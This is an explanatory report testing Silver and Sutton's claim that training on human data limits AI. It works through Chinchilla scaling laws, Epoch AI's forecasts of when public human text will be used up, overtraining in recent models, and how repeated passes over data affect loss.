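# The limits of imitating human data for reaching superhuman AI: mathematics, coding and science

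## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. A model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, nearly all of it by people. Much of what it can do therefore amounts to copying people's prose, proofs and computer code, along with their mistakes. To judge where the technology is heading, it helps to know how far copying can take a model, and whether a model can surpass people by copying them.

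Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that imitating human data is close to its limit. Both work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. David Silver led that work at Google DeepMind and helped build AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Richard Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Their paper was released in April 2025 as a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the paper with a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI come from machines that improve themselves with a lot of computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

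Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, based on this argument. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) puts its value at $5 billion. His financial interest is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but hardly a reason to reject his conclusion, since those who disagree have financial interests too. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, think language models can still improve a great deal, and all three companies sell such models.

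### The four claims

The argument against imitation takes up a single paragraph near the start of the paper. Silver and Sutton grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level". They then make four claims about what it cannot do, with mathematics, coding and science as the fields where the limit is nearest:

1. The supply claim: training has already consumed most of the high-quality human data, or soon will.
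2. The slowdown claim: progress that comes only from supervised learning on human data is slowing.
3. The ceiling claim: imitation by itself has not reached superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks, and probably cannot.
4. The discovery claim: new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what anyone now understands, so existing human data cannot capture them.

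None of these claims entails another, although they read as one argument, so each can be accepted or rejected separately. Text could run out while models are still getting better at using what they have. Progress could slow because of a shortage of computing power, even with plenty of text left. An imitator could outdo every individual by combining what thousands of people know, without discovering anything new.

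Counting the words on the internet isn't enough to check the supply claim, because Silver and Sutton define high-quality data as data that can "actually improve a strong agent's performance". Quality in this sense depends on the learner. A school algebra book might improve a weak model and do nothing for a strong one, so one also needs to know how much of the internet's text could still improve the best current models. The limit they describe is also on the knowledge *extracted* from human data, rather than on the data itself. A better training method might extract more knowledge from a fixed set of data, while a million more solutions to the same exercise might add nothing.

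The claimed slowdown applies only to progress from supervised learning, which is training on examples that each come with the right answer. For a language model, the right answer is the next word the human author wrote. So a slowdown in AI as a whole would not establish the claim, and rapid progress from other sources would not refute it.

The paper makes the ceiling claim in a weaker and a stronger form. Its opening passage says that imitation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence. Several pages later, it drops the "likely" and says of methods centred on human data that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". One new fact found by one imitator would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one. The weaker claim is more plausible and is the one worth testing.

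The discovery claim also has a trivial reading, that existing text does not contain proofs nobody has found. The argument requires the stronger claim that no learner could get from the existing text to a new proof. The two readings are very different in mathematics, because textbooks already contain the axioms and rules of inference needed to derive every theorem that remains to be proved from those axioms.

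Silver and Sutton cite no study and give no figures for any of the four claims in that passage, even though they call the slowdown "demonstrable". Their main example, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, comes afterwards and is more relevant to what trial and error can add than to the limits of imitation.

### How developers make a language model

Training starts with pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word. The model is a large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token the author wrote, and repeats this for trillions of tokens.

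The loss measures how well the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 per cent (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1.69 means about 18 per cent. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, since a question on the internet may well be followed by another question.

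In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers, many of them written by experts, and train the model to reproduce them. The training uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on different text.

Learning from checked outcomes trains a model on its own attempts at a problem. The model makes many attempts, and a test suite for code, a proof checker for proofs, or a laboratory measurement determines which ones succeed, rather than a person's opinion. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less probable. A successful attempt can be one that no person has ever written.

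Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation, because both train the model to reproduce what people wrote. Learning from checked outcomes is not imitation, although it starts from a model trained by imitation, and people usually choose the problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, another common step, fits neither description. People compare the model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Silver and Sutton still group it with the methods that rely on human data, arguing that raters cannot reward a strategy whose merits they fail to see.

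Most current systems seem to mix all three stages. Silver and Sutton observe that coding ability relies more and more on feedback from running the code, and even AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs before it generated a hundred million of its own. Headlines about new models are therefore a poor guide to whether the four claims are true. If a model proves a theorem that nobody had managed to prove, a defender of imitation can credit the pretraining, while Silver and Sutton can credit the training on checked outcomes. A disappointing model is just as ambiguous. Testing the four claims requires separating the effects of the stages, either by testing base models before any later training or by varying one stage while holding the others fixed.

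Silver's company is trying the extreme case, reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. This description comes from Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement and so not a neutral account. If the approach works, it will show that a machine can do without human text, but not that training on human text limits how capable a machine can become.

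### What a given amount of text is worth

To test the supply and slowdown claims one needs some way of saying how much a model gains from more text. The usual tool comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the losses. The field calls it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test their predictions:

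L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. Several words could follow "she opened the", and no amount of training reveals which one the author chose. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, while E stays constant.

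Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a size term of about 0.08 and a text term of about 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that took the same amount of computation to train, has 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is smaller, at 0.05, but its text term is larger, at 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. Chinchilla should therefore perform better despite being a quarter of Gopher's size, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that it did on nearly every benchmark they tried.

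A shortage of text would hurt because the text term stops shrinking when D stops growing, and no increase in model size can remove it. But the formula has diminishing returns even when text is abundant. With β at 0.28, halving the text term takes about twelve times as much text. A slowing fall in loss is therefore expected, and is not by itself a sign that anything is running out. The formula also does not show what a model with a given loss can do.

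The first of two rules of thumb that go with the law is that training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations, for a total of six. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this estimate was within about 10 per cent of a full count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters.

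The other rule is that, for a fixed budget of computation, the lowest loss comes from about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly constant across budgets because α and β are nearly equal, so model size and text should grow at the same rate. Together, the two rules make the budget equal to 120 × N², so a hundred times the computation calls for only ten times the text. A budget of 10^26 FLOPs, for example, calls for a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters and about 18 trillion tokens of text.

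The figure of 20 is a rough estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways, which gave 21, 27 and 94 trillion tokens for a model of one trillion parameters. The third method, which uses the formula itself, gave the much higher estimate because small differences between α and β have a large effect when extrapolating so far beyond the models in the experiment. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, focuses on this method because it bears on the shape of the law. The rule also seems to apply to code. On a dataset from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, the best allocation again scaled model and data in nearly equal proportions.

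The formula has two other limits that matter for the supply of text. The experiments used less than one epoch (a full pass over the data), so the formula doesn't cover training on repeated text. And using 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the cost of training a model to a given loss, but not necessarily the total cost of training and running it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models cost less to run. This practice, known as overtraining, uses up text faster than the rule would predict.

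### What counts as superhuman

"Superhuman" can mean better than the average person, better than the best expert, or able to discover things nobody knew. Evidence that settles the question for one standard may be useless for another.

Models trained by imitation passed the lowest bar, the performance of an ordinary person, some time ago. MMLU is a set of exam-like questions on 57 academic subjects. In a comparison that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, random guessing scores 25 per cent, the average human rater 34.5 per cent and the average expert 89.8 per cent. Chinchilla, which was trained only to imitate text, scored 67.6 per cent, far above the average rater and far below the average expert. The best experts would set a higher bar still. Beating an ordinary person on this test is less impressive than it sounds, because no ordinary person has studied 57 subjects, and a program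 trained on the textbooks for all of them has an obvious advantage.

Silver and Sutton set the bar for the ceiling claim higher than this, at the best expert. Their conclusion looks forward to abilities beyond "those possessed by any human". It makes most sense to use "superhuman" with this meaning, and always for a stated task, because a program can be superhuman at contest problems and mediocre at choosing which problems deserve attention. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, which is more than any of the four claims requires.

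The fourth claim uses discovery as its standard, which is different from beating the best expert. A program might solve every known type of problem faster and more accurately than any mathematician alive and never prove anything new, while ordinary mathematicians prove new theorems every week. A discovery by an imitator would therefore count against the fourth claim even if experts were much better than the imitator at most of their daily work.

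This report covers the supply claim first because it comes closest to a matter of counting: how much human text exists, when training will exhaust it, and how far repetition and text written by models can stretch it. The slowdown claim comes second because the meaning of a slowdown depends on whether text is short. The ceiling and discovery claims are next, and they would remain open even if the supply of text were endless. The report then covers what learning from checked outcomes adds. It ends with mathematics, coding and science, which it treats separately because they differ in how much people have written and how easily a machine can check an answer.

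## Estimating how much human text exists and when training will use it up

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much text the world has and when training will use it up. It comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks trends in AI. A June 2024 rewrite used new methods and moved the estimated date later. The figures below come from the 2024 version unless otherwise noted.

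The method compares the stock of public human text good enough to train on with the size of the dataset behind each year's largest training run. The stock grows slowly and datasets grow fast, so the forecast is the year in which a single dataset would be as large as the whole stock. The text is "used up" only in the sense that there is no more fresh text for making the next dataset bigger. Any number of developers can still train on the same web pages again. Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, compared the situation to a gold rush, but training on text doesn't remove it the way mining removes gold.

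### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so researchers estimated the size of Google's index. They picked 100 words, measured how often each one appears in a large sample of web documents, and checked how many results Google reports for it. If a word is on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The researchers used Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same word.

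The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which developers build many of their training sets. A token takes up about 4 bytes. The raw stock is therefore roughly

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published median is 510 trillion, probably because the authors ran a simulation that varied every input over its range instead of multiplying the central values. The difference is small compared with the 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

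The same arithmetic works for Common Crawl. The archive has 75 billion distinct addresses, which gives 131 trillion tokens, and the published figure is 130 trillion. (Common Crawl holds over 250 billion pages in all, but that number counts many addresses more than once. Its match with the size of Google's index is a coincidence.)

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on the whole web, including text behind a login, from the number of internet users instead of from web pages. Using statistics from the large platforms, they estimated that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, scaled the figure to the number of users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, with a range of 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion. Developers cannot reach much of this text,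 so the figure serves mainly as an upper limit on the indexed web. The two methods have little in common, so it is mildly reassuring that the estimate for the indexed web is lower than the estimate for the whole web.

It is unclear how fast the stock grows. Measured this way, Google's index has not grown over the past decade, although people add pages every day. Old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that between 2 and 16 per cent of links break each year, or Google may deliberately limit the size of its index. The paper's estimate is growth of 0 to 10 per cent a year. An error here would have little effect on the forecast. If the stock grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 10 per cent, it would be about 2.4 times larger after a decade, and training sets grow by that much in a single year.

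### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is advertising, boilerplate and near-copies, and a model gains little or nothing from it. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. The 10 per cent figure is based on an experiment in which a model did best when the researchers discarded nine tenths of the original text. Adding the discarded text back appeared to help no more than repeating the tenth they had kept.

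The filter reduces 510 trillion tokens to between 51 trillion and 204 trillion. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text.

The authors then adjusted for repetition, because a model can learn something from a second or third pass over the same page. They used an experiment that estimated the maximum gain from repetition at 3 to 15 times the original dataset, but lowered the top of that range to 5 because larger gains would take an impractical number of passes. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens after both adjustments, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

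There are two totals, about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text and about 300 trillion after counting repeated use in training. Journalists tend to confuse the two. The distinction matters when comparing the stock with a developer's published token count, which may or may not include repeats.

### Forecasting the demand

The simplest forecast assumes that training datasets will keep growing at their past rate. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that rate by fitting a line to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Datasets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.38, or about 2.4.

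The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. The paper's curves for dataset size and effective stock cross at 400 trillion, which would require datasets to grow fortyfold, or by 1.6 orders of magnitude. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 4.2 years, which puts the crossing in 2028. If the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens grows by 5 per cent a year, it reaches about 365 trillion by 2028, close to the 400 trillion at which the curves cross.

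The other forecast starts from computing power, since nobody enlarges a dataset without the computers to train on it. It uses the two rules of thumb from the previous section, that training takes C = 6ND operations and that the best dataset has D = 20N tokens. Replacing N with D/20 gives C = 6D²/20, and so

D = √(20C/6).

Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to reach 5 × 10^28 FLOPs in 2028. With that value for C, 20C/6 is about 1.67 × 10^29, and its square root is about 4.1 × 10^14, or 410 trillion tokens. This calculation arrives at the projected crossing by a different method.

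Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. A hundredth of the computation needs a tenth of the text, so the formula predicts that Grok 4 was trained on about 41 trillion tokens. Transformer, a news site about AI, describes Grok 4 as pretrained on more data than any other model to date but gives no count. The prediction assumes that xAI used all the computation for pretraining. If half went to reinforcement learning, the formula gives 29 trillion.

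Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold in 2.9 years, so a company that matched Grok 4 in the summer of 2025 would need the whole effective stock around mid-2028.

Villalobos and colleagues gave the two forecasts equal weight. The median date is 2028, and Epoch AI puts an 80 per cent range on it of 2026 to 2032. The range is narrow, despite a tenfold uncertainty about the stock and other uncertainties, because demand is growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 1 ÷ 0.38, or 2.6 years, and a twofold error moves it by less than ten months. To postpone the date by decades, someone would have to find thousands or millions of times more text, or demand would have to stop growing.

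That second argument is serious. Demand has grown because computing budgets have grown, and the authors expect limits on electricity, chip production and money to slow the growth after about 2030. Training would use up the stock of human text in 2030 if datasets grew by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, the bottom of the fitted range, and in 2027 if they grew by 0.48, the top.

### How overtraining moves the date

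All of this assumes about 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers overtrain their models. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, which is about 11 times the standard ratio.

Fivefold overtraining means 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, and the formula becomes D = √(100C/6). For the same computation, the developer needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. That increase is 0.35 orders of magnitude, or eleven months of growth in demand, so the crossing comes about a year earlier, in 2027. It also happens at less computation, around 6 × 10^27 FLOPs, where the new formula gives 316 trillion tokens.

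With hundredfold overtraining the factor is √100, or 10, and the date comes 2.6 years earlier, so Epoch AI's summary gives 2025 for that case. The authors built a simple model of a developer's revenue and costs and found that such extreme overtraining can maximise profit if demand responds strongly enough to price and quality. They did not expect the largest models to be overtrained this much, though, because training them that way would cost too much.

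### Why the first forecast gave an earlier date

The 2022 version forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026, though Epoch AI's later summary gives the date as 2024. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index still carried the projection in April 2024, saying the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. It also reported that the leader of the study behind the projection was already saying companies would not feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

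The estimate rose because its assumptions changed, not because anyone had found more text. The 2022 estimate of about 10 trillion tokens was based on modelling high-quality data as a roughly even mix of web pages and material that people had selected, such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web text can train a better model than selected material does. Because web text is far more plentiful, this raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can make several passes over the same data without much harm raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these changes bring the estimate to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion tokens, most of the way to the current 300 trillion.

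The forecasters moved the date by four years after two experiments, and they could easily have to move it again. Their first date was too early, as a critic of the supply claim would expect. But both experiments showed how to use existing text better, and there may not be many more gains of that size. For example, developers can gain only once from keeping good web pages they used to discard.

### Checking the forecasts against real training sets

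Several companies publish the number of tokens they trained on, and Epoch AI collects the figures. The table gives the token counts and computation for six recent models from its list. The last two columns show the number of tokens given by the formula D = √(20C/6) for each model's computation, and how that compares with the number the developer used.

| Model | Released | Tokens used | Computation (FLOPs) | Tokens by the formula | Used ÷ formula |
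|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11 trillion | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 trillion | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, preview (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 | 13 trillion | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.0 trillion | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.2 trillion | 5.1 |
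| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 3.8 trillion | 6.0 |

The 2022 estimate fails this check. Its total for high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens, but Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion by April 2024.

The 2024 version does much better. The largest dataset size that any company had published grew by a factor of 2.4, from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025. This matches the fitted trend exactly, but two models are weak evidence, and the agreement is partly luck. The forecast for hundredfold overtraining has not come true among the companies that publish their figures, since none of their datasets comes near 300 trillion tokens.

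Every developer in the table used more text than the formula gives. Squaring the last column gives the degree of overtraining, which is about 5 for Behemoth and about 80 for Qwen3. These factors are rough, because most of the models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and the rule of 20 comes from models that use all of them. Still, overtraining affects when the text will run out more than the size of the web does. A run with Grok 4's computation needs 41 trillion tokens at the standard ratio, 91 trillion with fivefold overtraining, and around 370 trillion at Qwen3's ratio, which is the entire effective stock. The companies with the largest budgets mostly keep their ratios secret.

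The list's entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, looks out of place. Epoch AI gives 150 trillion tokens for this model but only 23 trillion for a smaller model in the same family, released on the same day. Epoch AI probably inferred the larger figure from the estimated computation rather than taking it from a count that OpenAI disclosed. If it were right, a single model would already have trained on more tokens than all the distinct usable text contains, which is about 100 trillion.

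The list ends in August 2025, so it includes no models from 2026. On the fitted trend, the largest dataset would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026. If the forecast instead starts from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens and datasets grow 2.4 times a year, they will reach 400 trillion in January 2028. Epoch AI has published two other growth rates, apparently for different selections of models. Growth of 2.7 times a year moves the date to autumn 2027, and 3.7 times moves it to spring 2027.

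The 2.7 comes from Epoch AI's 2025 report, *AI in 2030*. It keeps the stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and concludes that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027, which is earlier than the old median but still inside the old range. The report expects no overall shortage of training data before 2030, because images, video and text written by models can fill the gap. Epoch AI seems to have changed its mind about images and video. The 2024 paper estimated that all the images and video on the web were equivalent to about 1,650 trillion text tokens and judged this too little to make much difference, while the 2025 report suggests that such data might increase the stock tenfold or more. Both figures depend on how many text tokens an image is counted as. The 2024 paper used 30, a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred.

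Later mentions of the 2026 to 2032 range usually don't add new evidence. According to Data Stewards, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still cites projections that human text will run out between those years, the same years Epoch AI gave in 2024.

Silver and Sutton wrote that training had consumed most of the high-quality data or soon would. Whether it already has depends on the filter. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens equal 70 per cent of the distinct text under the strictest filter and 18 per cent under the loosest. The claim that it soon will is better supported, because both figures would reach 100 per cent within a few years at the present rate of growth.

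### What happens at the crossing

Progress would not stop when training used up the stock of human text, because developers could still train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver the gains that up to a hundredfold increase in computation would normally bring, but would need a hundred to a thousand times more computation. Progress would continue at a falling rate for three to six years before levelling off.

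With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the Chinchilla formula puts the part of the loss due to limited text at 0.066 for 36 trillion tokens and 0.036 for 300 trillion. Using the whole effective stock would thus lower the loss by 0.03, and even infinite text could remove only another 0.036. Differences this small can matter, since the formula predicted a gap of only 0.05 between Gopher and the stronger Chinchilla. But these estimates apply the formula to as much as 600 times the largest dataset in the experiments behind it, so they are only roughly indicative.

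### How the count could be wrong

The estimate treats every page in Google's index as available for training. But a site's owner can allow Google's search crawler and block the programs that collect text for AI developers, usually with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers the site accepts. Compliance is voluntary, but a developer who complies loses the page. News organisations and forums that depend on their writing for income have the strongest reason to block collection, so the lost text is probably better than average. If blocking halved the stock, training would use up the text 0.8 years sooner. A company with licences, or with copies made before sites blocked collection, would lose less than a newcomer.

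Private text could delay that date. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total text on closed platforms by dividing the amount written on each of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit by that site's share of web traffic. The four estimates range from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion, so the method gives at best the right order of magnitude. They estimated that messaging apps hold over 1,000 trillion more tokens. That figure is probably too low, because they converted an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, while their own rule of 0.8 words per token gives about 7.

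Private text would raise the total to around 3,000 trillion tokens and delay its exhaustion by about a year and a half. The authors doubt that developers will use much of it, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, the text is split among competing companies, and social media posts probably teach a model less than web pages do. The last point seems decisive for mathematics, coding and science, since everyday messages contain very little of any of them. It does not apply to private code and unpublished research, which an estimate based on social media and messaging does not measure.

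The count also leaves out printed books that nobody has put online. Books are long, but there are too few of them to change the total much. In a sample of 301 books that Villalobos and colleagues used to compare ways of splitting text, the average book had about 587,000 characters, or 140,000 tokens. Scanning a million such books would yield 0.14 trillion tokens, and matching Qwen3's training set would take about 250 million. Scanning is worthwhile if a model learns much more from a page of a book than from a filtered web page, and the experiments behind the 2024 revision give some reason to doubt that it does.

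Hiring writers would be even harder. The authors estimate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day of the year, would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The opposite worry is that some of the text in the count was not written by humans. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center ran an AI-writing detector on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, captured between January 2021 and July 2026. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10 per cent showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third.

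The detection program sometimes flags human text as AI-written, and older pages show roughly how often. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it flagged about 1 per cent of pages on .com addresses, and nearly all of those must have been false alarms. By 2026 it flagged 9.4 per cent. This comparison would not reveal some of the AI text that the program misses.

The effect on the total stock is small so far. Removing a tenth of the text brings the crossing forward by about six weeks. The effect on growth is larger. If a model wrote or reworked more than a third of recent pages, human text is growing more slowly than the number of pages suggests, and a developer who wants text about recent events has to separate human writing from AI writing. Signs of AI are much rarer on university and government sites, appearing in about 1 per cent of pages on .edu and .gov addresses in 2026. A later section discusses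 whether training on AI-written pages harms a model.

The filter is the weakest part of the estimate, and it is where the 2022 forecast went wrong. Researchers have no agreed measure of quality. As a working definition, Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another of similar size if a model trained on it performs better. Applying this definition requires training models and comparing them, and the answer may depend on which models are used.

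Silver and Sutton's standard is stricter than Epoch AI's because it includes only data that would improve an already strong model. The stock of such data is smaller than Epoch AI's estimate, and it shrinks as models improve. It could be nearly exhausted in advanced mathematics while most of the web's text remains unused for training, and counting all that text would not detect the shortage.

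## Getting more out of the same human text

A developer who has used all the good text will still have computing power left. That power allows more passes over the same text, a larger model, or training methods that would be wasteful if text were plentiful. Researchers study this situation by deliberately training models on far too little text and looking for the method that works best.

### What a second pass is worth

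The standard estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new, so they replaced the number of tokens in it with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

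U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to the experiments. While R is small compared with R*, a repeated token counts nearly as much as a new one. After many passes, D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*), however much computation the developer uses.

The published value of R* is about 15.4. Four epochs mean three extra passes, so each unique token counts as 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 3.7 tokens. Four passes over a trillion tokens are worth about 3.7 trillion tokens of fresh text, and sixteen passes only 10.6 trillion. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues describe repetition as almost as good as new data up to four epochs and worthless at 40. By the formula, the fortieth pass adds about 8 per cent of what the first one did.

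### When repetition starts to hurt

This formula can show a model's improvement levelling off, but it can't show the model getting worse. Real models do get worse after enough passes, because they start to overfit. They memorise details of their training text, and their loss on text they have not seen goes up.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models to measure the damage. The models had 15 million to a billion parameters and made up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The resulting law counts repeated tokens as if they were new and then adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version the penalty is

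P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. More passes raise the penalty, and so does a model that is large relative to its text. The version that fits best is steeper on both counts. Doubling the extra passes multiplies the penalty by about 3.2, and doubling the size of the model multiplies it by about 2.5.

With the constants from that version, one can work out the best number of passes for a model of 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens:

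| Epochs | Extra loss from limited text | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The first few passes over the text help a lot. Going from 8 to 16 passes removes another 0.15 of the loss from limited text but adds 0.35 from overfitting, so the developer uses twice as much compute to train a worse model.

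Lovelace and colleagues then tested their law against the older one. They fixed the unique text at 500 million tokens and the computation at 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, used each law to choose the model size and number of epochs, and trained the resulting models. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. The model chosen with their law, which had 2.2 billion parameters and trained for 3 epochs, reached a perplexity of 17.73, while the one chosen with the older law, which had 950 million parameters and trained for 7 epochs, reached 19.34, a difference in loss of about 0.09.

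A companion test with half the computation is stronger evidence against the older law. The older law's recipe reached 18.65 in that test, so doubling the computation made its model worse. With the new law's recipe, the same doubling improved the result from 18.48 to 17.73.

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the Chinchilla formula that the older study built on, whose constants came from other researchers' experiments. With those constants, the formula explained only 71 per cent of the variation among the runs without repetition. Refitting the constants raised this to 99 per cent, and with the new constants the older study's law also favours larger models.

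This diagnosis is convincing, but it does not easily explain one result. At about 10^22 FLOPs, Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model of 6.34 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs with one of 8.67 billion trained for 7.1 epochs, and the smaller model reached a lower loss (2.359 against 2.376). Each run used 500 times more computation than the largest budget in the 2026 comparison of the two laws. The models were also much smaller relative to their text, so the two studies may both be right within the ranges they tested.

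### Training as if computation were free

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model trained on a fixed amount of text can get when computation is unlimited. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,400 average books.

They began with the obvious recipe, tuning the number of passes and the size of the model. The best loss they could reach was 3.75. Too many passes made the loss rise, and so did too many parameters: a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. (Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such runs too, and excluded most of them before fitting their formula.)

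The first remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if training keeps pushing it away from zero. This discourages memorisation because patterns that recur in thousands of documents provide that repeated push, while details peculiar to one document mostly don't. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues, who trace that value to a 2020 paper, found that their two largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times as high.

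With strong weight decay, larger models were better again, and the loss followed a simple curve:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is in billions of parameters. The second term shrinks to zero as the model grows, so the curve approaches 3.43, its asymptote. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by their asymptotes, because a comparison at a fixed budget would favor whichever recipe needs the least computation. If text is scarce and computation keeps growing, the relevant measure is the loss each recipe approaches with unlimited computation. Nobody can train an infinitely large model, so an asymptote is an extrapolation, in this case from four models.

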